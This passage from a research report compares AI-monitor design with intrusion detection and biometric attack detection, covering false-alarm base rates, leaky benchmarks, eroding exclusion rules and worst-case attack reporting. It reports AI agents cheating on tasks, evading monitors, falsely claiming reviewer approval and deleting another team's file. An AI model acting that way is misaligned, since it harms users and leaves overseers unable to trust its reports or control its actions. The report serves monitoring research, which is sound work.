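Removing a *passing mention* would change almost nothing in the citing paper. For example, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, studied alarms from monitors that watch AI agents. In four combinations of dataset and monitor, between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false. The paper cites three works to support the point that somebody has to investigate each false alarm. These works appear to come from security operations centres, where analysts review alerts about possible attacks.

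Those analysts, like the people who review alarms from AI agents, have too many alerts and too little time. But Yan and colleagues propose a solution from machine learning. Their method starts from a small set of runs known to be safe and a pile of unchecked alarms, and ranks the alarms so that reviewers first see the ones most likely to be false. They compare it with eight methods from the same branch of machine learning, with the monitor's own scores, and with a language model that judges the alarms again. They don't list any method for sorting security alerts among these comparisons. The paper's method and results would be the same without the three references, yet someone simply counting citations could record them as three links to intrusion detection.

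Some mentions are even looser. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write in an appendix that jailbreaks are an important topic in AI safety, and cite eight papers. Judging by their titles, these cover topics such as attacks on image segmentation and on models trained across many devices. None of the titles mentions jailbreaks, and several of the papers are by members of the same group.

An *analogy* has more influence, because it can change what an author proposes. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) draws on immunology and cybersecurity to argue for how the field should develop. Both subjects rely on several layers of defence against attackers that adapt. Someone building AI monitors could reasonably conclude from this that two different monitors are better than one.

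How much a second monitor helps depends on how much its misses overlap with the first's, which we can't learn from the analogy. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of bad cases. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of bad cases. If they rely on the same signs, they may miss exactly the same cases, and the second monitor would add only false alarms. Measuring the overlap requires running both monitors on the same attacks, and an analogy can be a good reason to do that experiment.

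Authors *put a result to use* when removing it would change their method or their numbers. The six papers contain good examples, but the results used come from outside the five fields. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues used AUROC to measure how often their reward model (the model that scores responses during training) gives a higher score to an undetected lie than to an honest answer. They cited a 1982 article from the journal *Radiology* that explains what AUROC means.

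Schirmer and colleagues take their method from statistics. They want a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below a limit ε. One of their two ways of finding it works as follows:

1. Collect n conversations that are known to be harmless and resemble those the monitor will see.
2. For each possible threshold, count how many of the n the monitor would flag. Call this number k.
3. Choose the most sensitive threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most ε.

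With 99 harmless conversations and a limit of 5%, the monitor may flag no more than four, because (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) is exactly 5%. The extra 1 accounts for the next, unseen conversation. The false-alarm rate then stays within the limit, on average over possible calibration sets. A similar calculation on bad conversations limits the share that the monitor misses. This second guarantee is less reliable against an adversary, because it assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the calibration set.

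Controlling false alarms is a central concern in intrusion detection, but Schirmer and colleagues cite a short overview in a medical journal for the distinction between false alarms and missed detections. In the terms this report uses for lost results, the distinction arrived by another route.

Sadhu and colleagues gained even more from a borrowed test. Researchers in natural language processing had tested whether a program that is supposed to compare two sentences can get the right answer from only one of them. Sadhu and colleagues applied this test to a detector that reads a rule and a description of what a company did, then scores whether the company complied. The detector's average AUROC over 20 areas of regulation was 0.952 with the correct rule, 0.955 with no rule, and 0.955 with a rule from the wrong area. It had evidently learned what violations tend to sound like, which the score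 of 0.952 alone would not have revealed.

People who write about AI monitors use results from other fields, sometimes very well. In these papers, the results come mainly from statistics and research on language, fields that people trained in machine learning are likely to know already.

A paper can also use a result without citing it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report how their detector performs at five false-alarm rates. On one well-known attack, it catches 95% of jailbreaks when it may flag 10% of harmless prompts, 74% when it may flag 1%, and only 19% when it may flag 0.1%. Reporting the strict settings, where the detector looks weak, is good practice. However, half of the prompts in their tests are jailbreaks, so the 94% precision they report at a 5% false-alarm rate would be far lower in real traffic, where jailbreaks are presumably much rarer. Neither the good practice nor the problem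 can be seen from the paper's reference list.

### A study that would settle the matter

A proper study would have to define its corpus before anyone looked at a reference list. It could draw a random sample from all papers, preprints and forum posts from 2023 to 2026 that build or test a monitor for an AI system. The search terms should describe AI monitors and leave out the names of the older fields. The study should include papers by security researchers but label them, so that readers can see the result with and without them.

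A sample of about 75 papers would be enough to show that citations to the five fields are very rare, if they are. Reliably detecting a difference between AI safety and a comparison field would take roughly 200 papers from each, if 10% of AI safety papers and 20% of the comparison papers cite the five fields.

Two people should read the title and abstract of each cited work, label its field independently, and report how often they agree. Keywords fail, as the statistics journals show, and the place of publication is not enough because security conferences now publish many papers on jailbreaks. General methods such as anomaly detection need a separate rule, written in advance, or the result will depend on how cases like the 2003 paper are labeled.

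Research on spotting abusive posts on social media might serve as the *baseline*, because it also builds detectors against adversaries, uses modern machine learning and has grown quickly. The papers from the two fields should match in year and number of references. If both fields cite intrusion detection equally rarely, there may still be a problem, but it would not be specific to AI safety.

The hardest part is deciding whether an uncited result was *relevant*. Anyone who already believes in the gap will tend to see missed opportunities everywhere, so the people who judge relevance should not know what a paper cites. The procedure could go like this:

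1. Specialists in each older field write down their most useful results, with the conditions under which each one holds. They do this before reading any of the AI papers.
2. The organisers add some decoys, which are sound results that have no bearing on monitors.
3. Coders receive the methods and results of each AI paper without its authors, related work or references. They decide whether each result on the list bears on the paper and, if it does, whether the paper applies it.
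4. Only then do the organisers compare these judgements with the reference lists.

The decoys do the same job as the rule from the wrong area in the test by Sadhu and colleagues. If coders call the decoys relevant about as often as the real results, their judgements are worthless. If the coders pass that check, each relevant result falls into one of four groups:

| | The paper cites the older field for the result | The paper does not |
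|---|---|---|
| **The paper applies the result** | In use with credit | Rediscovered, or arrived by another route |
| **The paper does not apply it** | Passing mention or analogy | Candidate for an absent result |

Lost results would fall in the lower right cell, but a single paper's failure to apply a result proves little, because its authors may have lacked space or suitable data. Before calling a result lost, a researcher would have to find it in that cell for every paper to which it was relevant, and then search for it under other names. The upper right cell also needs follow-up, because authors may have rediscovered a result or learned it in a statistics course. The quickest way to find out is to ask them.

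## Intrusion detection: false alarms and misleading benchmarks

Intrusion detection is the automatic search of computer and network records for signs of a break-in. James Anderson, an American security consultant, proposed it in a 1980 report. He reasoned that someone who logs in with a stolen account will probably behave differently from its owner, for instance by working at odd hours or reading far more data, and that the system's logs would show the difference. In 1985, Dorothy Denning and Peter Neumann of SRI International, a research institute in California, set out requirements and a model for a real-time detector.

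Designers have since relied on two strategies, often in combination. *Signature detection* compares activity with descriptions of known attacks. It raises few false alarms if the descriptions are precise, but it misses attacks that nobody has described. *Anomaly detection* models normal activity and flags whatever departs from it. It can catch a new kind of attack, but it may also flag harmless activity, such as an accountant working late at the end of the tax year. Both strategies have counterparts in AI monitoring. A classifier that learns from examples of jailbreaks is closer to signature detection, though it can generalise further. The one-class support vector machine that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried is an anomaly detector.

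### Axelsson's calculation

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) calculated how low a detector's false-alarm rate must be for people to take its alarms seriously. Its example is a small network with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The network's computers write about a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 0.00002.

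Precision then follows from Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. A share *pd* of all records belong to intrusions and trigger an alarm. A share (1 − *p*)*f* are harmless and trigger one anyway. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, this is 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.0000099998), or about two-thirds. (The 1999 text has 0.66%, a misprint. The journal version of 2000 has 66%, on a page that Beznosov (2012) reproduces in *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides.) Axelsson also gives results for a less sensitive detector and for a higher false-alarm rate:

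| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing three intrusions in ten lowers precision by only eight points, but a hundredfold rise in false alarms makes almost every alarm wrong. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's performance more than the ability to recognise intrusions. He doubted that even signature detectors could reach a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the attacks.

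The requirement of 1 in 100,000 rests on a concern about trust as well as on Bayes' rule. If ten records make up one event, the network has 100,000 events a day, and the detector in the top row raises about three alarms, one of which is false. One officer could easily check all three, but Axelsson was concerned that an officer who finds about half of the alarms false will soon learn to ignore them all. The 2000 version cites studies of people who operate other equipment with alarms, and suggests that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

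How much precision is enough also depends on the stakes. An alarm is worth checking if its chance of being correct, multiplied by the harm a check would prevent, exceeds the cost of the check. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so checking them all is worthwhile only if stopping an intrusion saves more than 51 checks cost. Few people would accept those odds to stop a nuisance, but an AI developer might well accept them to stop sabotage of its safety research.

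### Rare sabotage and common cheating

The same formula gives very different results for AI systems, depending on how often they misbehave. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. It includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

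Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating runs and flags 1% of honest ones. These are invented rates, and a real monitor's would probably differ between the two models. In 10,000 runs of each model, the monitor would do as follows:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | 80 | 6,280 |
| Cheating runs caught | 72 | 5,652 |
| Cheating runs missed | 8 | 628 |
| False alarms | 99 | 37 |
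| Precision | 42% | 99% |
| Share of unflagged runs with cheating | 0.08% | 15% |

For the model that seldom cheats, more than half of the alarms are false, but a run without an alarm almost certainly contains no cheating. For the model that often cheats, nearly every alarm is correct, but about one in seven runs without an alarm contains cheating. The developer of the second model should worry about missed cases, and would probably do better to retrain the model than to refine the monitor.

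Deliberate sabotage is presumably much rarer than cheating. If one run in 100,000 contained sabotage, the same monitor would raise about 1,100 false alarms for each correct one. Half of the alarms are correct when the false-alarm rate roughly equals the base rate multiplied by the detection rate. For sabotage this rare, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 110,000, close to the figure that Axelsson thought unattainable for intrusions. A rate a thousand times higher is acceptable for common cheating, so a single threshold is unlikely to suit both.

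Developers can't simply take the base rate from a published test, because the rate depends heavily on the circumstances. Gray Swan's scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, which ordinary work may not. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a report from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% included severe cases of evading a monitor, and about 2% included severe cases of misrepresenting success.

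Estimates of cheating on similar tasks can also differ widely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found that 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. NIST, the American standards institute, had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from a benchmark called Cybench. The different denominators do not explain the gap, because cheated successes made up about 15% of all attempts in Kouremetis's study. The strictest anti-cheating prompt reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%.

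The base rate can change while a system is running. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) placed AI agents in networks of 256. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The monitor in the table would have a precision of 99% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 65% among the others.

A low base rate is hard to measure because the measuring tool also makes mistakes. If a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate watched a model that never cheated, it would flag 1% of runs as cheating, which is more than Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes precautions against this. The institute revised its AI monitor several times to reduce false alarms and then tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified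 by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, the institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

AI safety researchers evidently know about base rates, though they don't always apply the idea. Several of their papers give both rates that Axelsson's formula requires. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report a precision of 94%, which would fall to about 14% if one prompt in 100 were a jailbreak. Bayes' rule is taught in statistics courses, so the idea probably didn't come from intrusion detection.

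### Why anomaly detectors stayed in the laboratory

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors that used machine learning, but hardly anyone ran one on a working network. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who had built and operated network monitors, tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argue from experience and report no new experiments.

They pointed out that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has already seen than at finding meaningful exceptions. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector usually has only examples of normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspicious. That would make sense in a closed world, where the examples cover everything normal, but real network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities turn up all the time.

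Mistakes also have unusually serious consequences in this field. An online shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, but a false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Even an alarm worth attention may be hard to interpret, because the detector has only found something unusual and the analyst needs to know whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson named this problem the *semantic gap*. The right interpretation can depend on local policy, since a university may allow file sharing that a company forbids.

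Finally, researchers had little good data to test their detectors on. Real traffic contains private information, so organisations seldom share it. Many papers still relied on public datasets of artificial traffic from the late 1990s. A detector could do well on these and be useless elsewhere.

A lecture from Stanford lists the advice that follows from this:

- Give the detector a narrow task.
- Prefer recognising known classes of activity to searching for outliers.
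- Combine measurements over suitable periods of time, which evens out some of the variation.
- Process the alerts further before showing them to anyone, and add information that helps the analyst check them quickly.
- Find out what the detector can and cannot detect, and why.
- Consider using machine learning only to discover which measurements matter, and then build a simpler detector from those.

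Much of this applies to AI monitors. Users ask language models about almost anything, so an unusual conversation is weak evidence of harm. Some developers already follow the advice to keep the task narrow. For example, Alfano and colleagues' probe is designed to detect only cyber misuse. AI developers also have an advantage because they can produce examples of bad behaviour on demand. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues had tens of thousands of transcripts with false statements to train on, while a network administrator could hardly collect that many real break-ins. Developers can use such examples to train a classifier instead of searching for outliers, but the examples cover only misbehaviour that somebody thought to produce.

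### Benchmarks that were too easy

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. When the reviewers were unsure, they gave the authors the benefit of the doubt. Every paper still had at least three of the mistakes. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem, and 73% gave the model information that it would not have in practice. These figures include papers that were only partly affected by a mistake.

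The base-rate fallacy was one of the rarer mistakes, fully present in only 10% of the papers. More than half at least partly relied on unsuitable performance measures, such as ones that hide low precision. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the 30 papers' authors, and 49 replied. Security researchers had had Axelsson's result for twenty years, yet 77% of the respondents agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in their field. If an AI safety paper makes a similar mistake, the distance between AI safety and security may have little to do with it.

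In one experiment, Arp and colleagues compared a complex detector, Kitsune, with a very simple one. Kitsune computes 115 features for each network packet and passes them to 12 small neural networks, whose outputs go to a thirteenth. The test data consist of 119 minutes of traffic from three computers and nine smart devices, during which the malicious program Mirai begins to spread. The simple detector only counts the packets in a ten-second window. It raises an alarm if the count lies far outside the range for clean traffic, using the rule by which many statistics programs mark outliers in a box plot.

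| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% |
| Packet count alone | 0.998 | 99.6% |

The comparison between Kitsune and packet counting shows that the test was too easy. Harmless traffic appears to stop when the Mirai attack begins, and the attack sends so many packets that counting them is enough to detect it. Success on this recording therefore doesn't justify Kitsune's complexity. Arp and colleagues do not claim that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, or that Kitsune is useless against other attacks.

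Another experiment shows how a detector can learn the wrong thing. Arp and colleagues trained a detector of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's app store and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. It caught 96.4% of the malicious apps. When both kinds came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%. The problem was easy to miss because accuracy, the share of all apps classified correctly, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless was a link to Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where the apps came from.

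The same thing can happen with AI monitors. If the deceptive transcripts in a dataset come from one set of prompts and the honest ones from another, a probe may learn to recognise the prompts. The rule-checking detector that Sadhu and colleagues tested had a related fault, since it did equally well without the rule. Researchers could guard against this with little effort by running a simple baseline, such as checking how well transcript length or a short list of suspicious words separates the good cases from the bad.

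*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) examined how researchers divide their data for training and testing. A single attack campaign can produce thousands of nearly identical connection records. If researchers split these records at random, the detector trains on near-copies of the records in the test. Campos therefore kept each campaign's records together and tested detectors only on campaigns they had not trained on. The table gives the best *F1 score* for telling attacks from harmless traffic. This score combines precision and detection rate, and is high only if both are high.

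| Training and test data | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, random split | 0.997 |
| CIC-IDS2017, whole campaigns held out | 0.596 |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, whole campaigns held out | 0.949 |
| CIC-IDS2018, whole campaigns held out | 0.767 |
| Trained on 2017, tested on 2018 | 0.776 |
| Trained on 2018, tested on 2017 | 0.459 |

The detector that scored 0.596 on the strict test caught only 47% of the attack records, whereas a score of 0.997 suggests that the problem is solved. Leakage between training and test data cannot explain the whole drop from 0.997 to 0.596, because the same strict test gives 0.949 with corrected labels and records. Errors in the original dataset must account for much of the difference, although Campos also kept only successful attacks in the corrected version, and those may be easier to detect. Some of the held-out campaigns used tools that the detector had never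 seen, so the strict test also measures how well it handles new attacks.

One detector still did well under the strict test when it only had to separate attacks from harmless traffic. On UNSW-NB15, an older dataset, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was 99.3%. When it also had to name the type of attack, its balanced accuracy was 38.2%.

For AI monitors, the counterpart of a campaign is a group of transcripts from one scenario or prompt template. A random split can put nearly identical transcripts in both the training and test sets, so researchers should hold out whole scenarios, just as tests of jailbreak detectors should hold out whole attack families. Detectors trained on one of the two CIC datasets did poorly on the other, even though the datasets share features, attack types and most of their tools. A monitor that works on one company's agents may likewise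 need fresh testing on another's.

### What false alarms do to the people who review them

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or roughly two to thirteen a day, corresponded to real attacks. Another 49% correctly matched the activity that the rule described, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. In a separate study the paper cites, analysts described false-alarm shares of nearly 99%.

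The usual response is to add an exclusion to the noisy rule so that it ignores some harmless situation. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied what happens to exclusions after they are added to the rules in Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. One of the rules detects programs that read the part of Windows memory where passwords can be found. In November 2021, a maintainer added one line to stop it from flagging a standard Windows program. The change was reasonable, as most exclusions are when someone adds them.

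Over nine years and 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Many would help an attacker. Among exclusions that name a file path, 64.1% apply to any program with the right filename, so an intruder without special privileges could use them by renaming a file.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that this happens because people usually review a rule when it raises an alarm, and an exclusion stops the alarms. Also, no one is responsible for removing the exclusion later, although someone was responsible for adding it when the noise appeared.

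There was no sign that maintainers took more care with rules that had no backup. Of the 71 exclusions on rules that were the only cover for some attack technique, 63 (89%) remained in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on other rules. But 71 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The study has other limits. Its software identifies exclusions from changes in the rules' text, and one author checked a sample by hand without a second rater. The Sigma maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, so they may behave differently from analysts in a single company. The study also includes no direct observation of tired people, and some exclusions probably persist because they are still correct. Even so, the results show that pressure to reduce false alarms can gradually reduce what a detector catches without anyone deciding that it should.

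The same thing can happen to AI monitors. A developer can raise a threshold, drop a noisy category or add an instruction to a monitor's prompt to ignore some harmless behaviour. Each change reduces the false alarms that people see, but may also make the monitor miss more without anyone noticing. The researchers at UK AISI addressed this by reducing their monitor's false alarms and also estimating how much cheating it missed. Developers could repeat such a test after every change and give each exclusion an expiry date.

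### When AI models review the alarms

AI developers increasingly use one AI model to check the alarms that another raises, which makes some lessons from intrusion detection less important, especially those about fatigue. An AI reviewer that examines each alarm in a fresh conversation doesn't remember earlier false alarms, so Axelsson's argument that people stop trusting a detector when half of its alarms are false would not apply. The limit becomes the cost of computation. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate on a million runs a day raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, which would overwhelm a small team, but having a cheap model review them might be affordable.

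If an AI reviewer works through a long queue in one conversation, however, its earlier verdicts could influence later ones. Researchers could easily test this by placing the same real case after zero, ten or a hundred false alarms and checking whether the reviewer becomes more likely to dismiss it.

Bayes' rule applies to AI reviewers as much as to people, but a second check can help a great deal. In the earlier example, 0.8% of runs contain cheating and 42% of alarms are correct. If a reviewer confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones, precision rises to 98%, while the share of cheating runs caught falls from 90% to 81%. This assumes that the reviewer and the monitor make unrelated mistakes. If the same harmless behaviour triggers errors in both, so that the reviewer confirms half of the false alarms, precision rises only to 57%. Two models from the same developer may well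 share such errors.

A language model can also narrow Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap, because it can read a suspicious transcript and explain what seems to be wrong, which a probe's score alone doesn't do. But the explanation may be plausible and mistaken, and the model may be reading text from a system that is trying to mislead it. In Transluce's study of coding sessions, some agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. An approval should therefore come from a record that the agent under review cannot write to.

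Misbehaviour can also spread by example after a reviewer correctly flags it, if other agents can still see the offending work. In one of Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had already rejected.

False alarms still cause problems when people stop reading them. If a system automatically blocks a conversation or stops an agent, its mistakes disrupt the user, as with the refusals that limited the use of Anthropic's earlier classifiers. People also have to decide what to do about the alarms that the AI reviewer confirms, so they still risk fatigue, even with fewer alarms to handle.

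Using AI reviewers, which don't tire, doesn't make a misleading benchmark more reliable. If the bad transcripts in a test differ from the harmless ones in length or origin, an AI reviewer can tell them apart by that difference, as Kitsune did. AI reviewers could, however, take on the neglected job of re-examining old exclusions. Each month, they could check whether the original reason for each exclusion still holds and test whether an attacker could exploit that exclusion.

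## Biometrics: reporting the worst attack instead of the average

A presentation attack is an attempt to mislead a biometric sensor by showing it something false, such as a photograph held up to a phone's camera, a mask of someone else's face or a fake fingerprint. Some attackers want to pass as a particular person, for instance to get into that person's bank account. Others, such as people on a watch list, only want to avoid recognition. Many biometric systems therefore include a separate detector to check whether the face, finger or eye is genuine before the system checks whose it is.

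*Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan et al., 2025) outlines how detectors of face attacks developed. Early ones measured skin texture or the faint colour changes a pulse produces in skin. Later ones used neural networks that learned the signs of an attack from examples, and recent ones adapt large models already trained on images and text. The attacks changed too, from printed photographs to high-quality screens and masks. According to *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (Otroshi Shahreza, Khan et al., 2026), detectors validated on one generation of attacks routinely do worse on the next.

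### The standard error rates

The rules for testing these detectors come from the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose current edition is *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). The standard groups attack instruments into *species*, each made by a common method. Fake fingerprints of a hundred people belong to one species if they are all made from the same material in the same way. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is an attack family.

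Two error rates describe a detector:

- The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attacks with one species that the detector accepts as genuine. It equals 1 minus the detection rate for that species.
- The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector flags as attacks. This is the false-alarm rate.

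To summarise results across several species, the standard uses the APCER of the most successful one within a given *attack potential*, a measure of what an attacker can do with a certain level of knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. Suppose an amateur could make three species, and the detector accepts 1%, 2% and 30% of attacks with them. The figure for amateurs is 30%, although the average is 11%. A fourth species that only a specialist laboratory could make would count at a higher attack potential, so it would not change the amateur figure.

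### Why an average misleads

The standard's introduction explains the reason with an example that also appeared in the previous edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2017). Testers try ten species on two systems. System 1 detects every attack that uses one of the first nine species but none that use the tenth, so it detects 90% on average. System 2 detects 85% of attacks with each species. System 1 has the better average, but anyone who learns about the tenth species can defeat it every time. System 1 is better if something prevents attackers from using that species.

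If a share *w* of attacks uses a given species and the detector misses a share *m* of those, the overall share of missed attacks is the sum of *wm* over all species. A plain average assumes that attackers use every species equally often. An attacker who knows the miss rates will use only the species with the highest rate, and the sum then equals that rate. In the example, System 2 is safer than System 1 when more than 15% of attacks use the tenth species.

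Attackers don't need inside information to find the weakness. Someone who tries the ten species in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average to get past System 1, and 6.7 to get past System 2 if the attempts on System 2 are independent. A limit of three attempts would favour System 1, which would let through 30% of these attackers, compared with 39% for System 2. But anyone who gets past System 1 has a method that always works and can sell it to others, while someone who gets past System 2 would still face an 85% chance of detection next time.

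Biometrics researchers and testers don't always follow the standard's approach. The US Department of Homeland Security measured the highest APCER across species in one test of commercial systems, with a target below 3%, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Research papers, however, often use averages. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026) reports the mean of APCER and BPCER for comparison with earlier work, while noting that the 2017 standard had deprecated it. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) defines a single APCER for all attacks, and *VISER* (2026) ranks iris methods by averages over attack types. AI safety papers may therefore report averages for reasons other than ignorance of biometrics.

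### Unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar datasets

A detector with a low error rate for every species in its test may still fail on a new species, or on a familiar one recorded with a different camera. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, measured the effect of changing datasets. They took 24 general-purpose image models and, without changing them, trained a small linear classifier on each model's output, much as AI safety researchers train probes on activations. They trained each classifier on one of four datasets and tested it on all four. The table gives the average of APCER and BPCER, which is 50% for random guessing.

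| Detector | Tested on the training dataset | Tested on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B, the best within a dataset | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, the best across datasets | 12.6% | 31.6% |
| DeepPixBiS, a network built for this task | 3.4% | 43.1% |

When trained on one of the datasets, DeepPixBiS made no errors on that dataset's test images, but its error rate on the other three was 47% to 61%. Lorenz and colleagues point out that their results understate what the image models could do, because adapting the models themselves reduces the errors. *CPG-PAD* (2026) reports an average error of 5.3% for an adapted model on the same twelve combinations of datasets. That figure is probably somewhat too low because the thresholds came from the test data, as the paper acknowledges.

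*CPG-PAD* also includes a test on unseen attacks. The researchers trained on 13 attack types, tested on the fourteenth, and repeated this with each type as the unseen one. The table shows how many genuine users a detector would reject if its threshold let through 1% of attacks of the unseen type.

| Detector | Average over 14 types | Worst type |
|---|---|---|
| CPG-PAD | 6.7% | 57.5% |
| CLIP, the starting point for CPG-PAD | 11.1% | 64.0% |
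| ViT-B/16, an image model from earlier work | 13.9% | 50.2% |

CPG-PAD has the best average, but ViT-B/16 does best on the worst attack type, which for all three detectors is a covering over the eyes. Most of CPG-PAD's improvement over CLIP came from cosmetic make-up, for which rejections fell from 61.7% to 22.6%. The differences in the last column may be partly due to chance. All the figures are also better than we could expect from a real system, because nobody can set a threshold using the scores of an unseen attack.

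Manasa and colleagues introduced a new attack to the research literature, using nylon masks printed with people's faces. They bought 28 masks from an online shop and tried them on five existing detectors without retraining the detectors. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal, ranged from 2.0% for the best detector to 17.4% for the worst when the mask covered the wearer's face. The detector that did best on this test came third when participants wore the mask on the back of the head. The weakest detector's results also varied widely with the choice of training datasets.

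Lorenz and colleagues describe two common remedies for poor generalisation. *Domain adaptation* adjusts a detector using data from the place where it will operate, and *domain generalisation* trains it on several datasets so that it relies less on the peculiarities of any one. Adding more data usually helps, but not on every target dataset. In one set of tests in *CPG-PAD*, adding a large dataset raised the detection rate at 1% false alarms from 12% to 74% on one target and from 67% to 76% on another, but lowered it from 71% to 61% on a third.

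Other researchers try to avoid depending on examples of attacks. Diff-IrisPAD, an anomaly detector, models only genuine irises. In *Generalist Multimodal LLMs Gain Biometric Expertise via Human Salience*, Piland, Dowling and colleagues (2026) note that no one can collect data on future, unknown attacks. They gave general-purpose AI models written descriptions of the signs that people look for in a fake iris. With these descriptions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed both a specialised network and human examiners, though the test set had only 224 images.

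These efforts have not made commercial detectors reliably good. In a later Homeland Security test, only one of 12 systems that require no action from the user met the limit for accepted attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, so a system can do well on both measures.

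### Jailbreak detectors, family by family

Detectors of jailbreaks have similar weaknesses. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) and, for comparison, a simple check for improbable text. The tests covered four language models and twelve families of jailbreak. The paper gives the fullest results for MTK, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, which tracks how closely a prompt resembles known prompts, layer by layer.

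They first chose thresholds that should flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. With these thresholds, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. GradSafe, the linear probe and the text check also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect on three. A threshold based on only 200 prompts could miss its target by chance, but chance would seldom push the rate above about 9%.

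The main cause was that MTK tends to score real users' prompts as more suspicious than Dolly's. Sample size mattered less, because when Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold with an equally small sample of real prompts, the false-alarm rate was lower than with Dolly. MTK also uses other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which probably makes the problem worse. Schirmer and colleagues' method for limiting false alarms requires calibration data that resemble real traffic, and Dolly's curated prompts did not.

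Tehabsim and colleagues then set new thresholds using real users' prompts, which brought MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. The table gives MTK's results before and after this recalibration. The last three columns are all from after it.

| Language model | False alarms with the Dolly threshold | Average detection rate | Detection rate for the worst family | AUROC for the worst family |
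|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 57.0% | 3.4% | 0.902 |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 74.2% | 0.2% | 0.918 |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 60.8% | 10.8% | 0.925 |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 55.4% | 2.6% | 0.850 |

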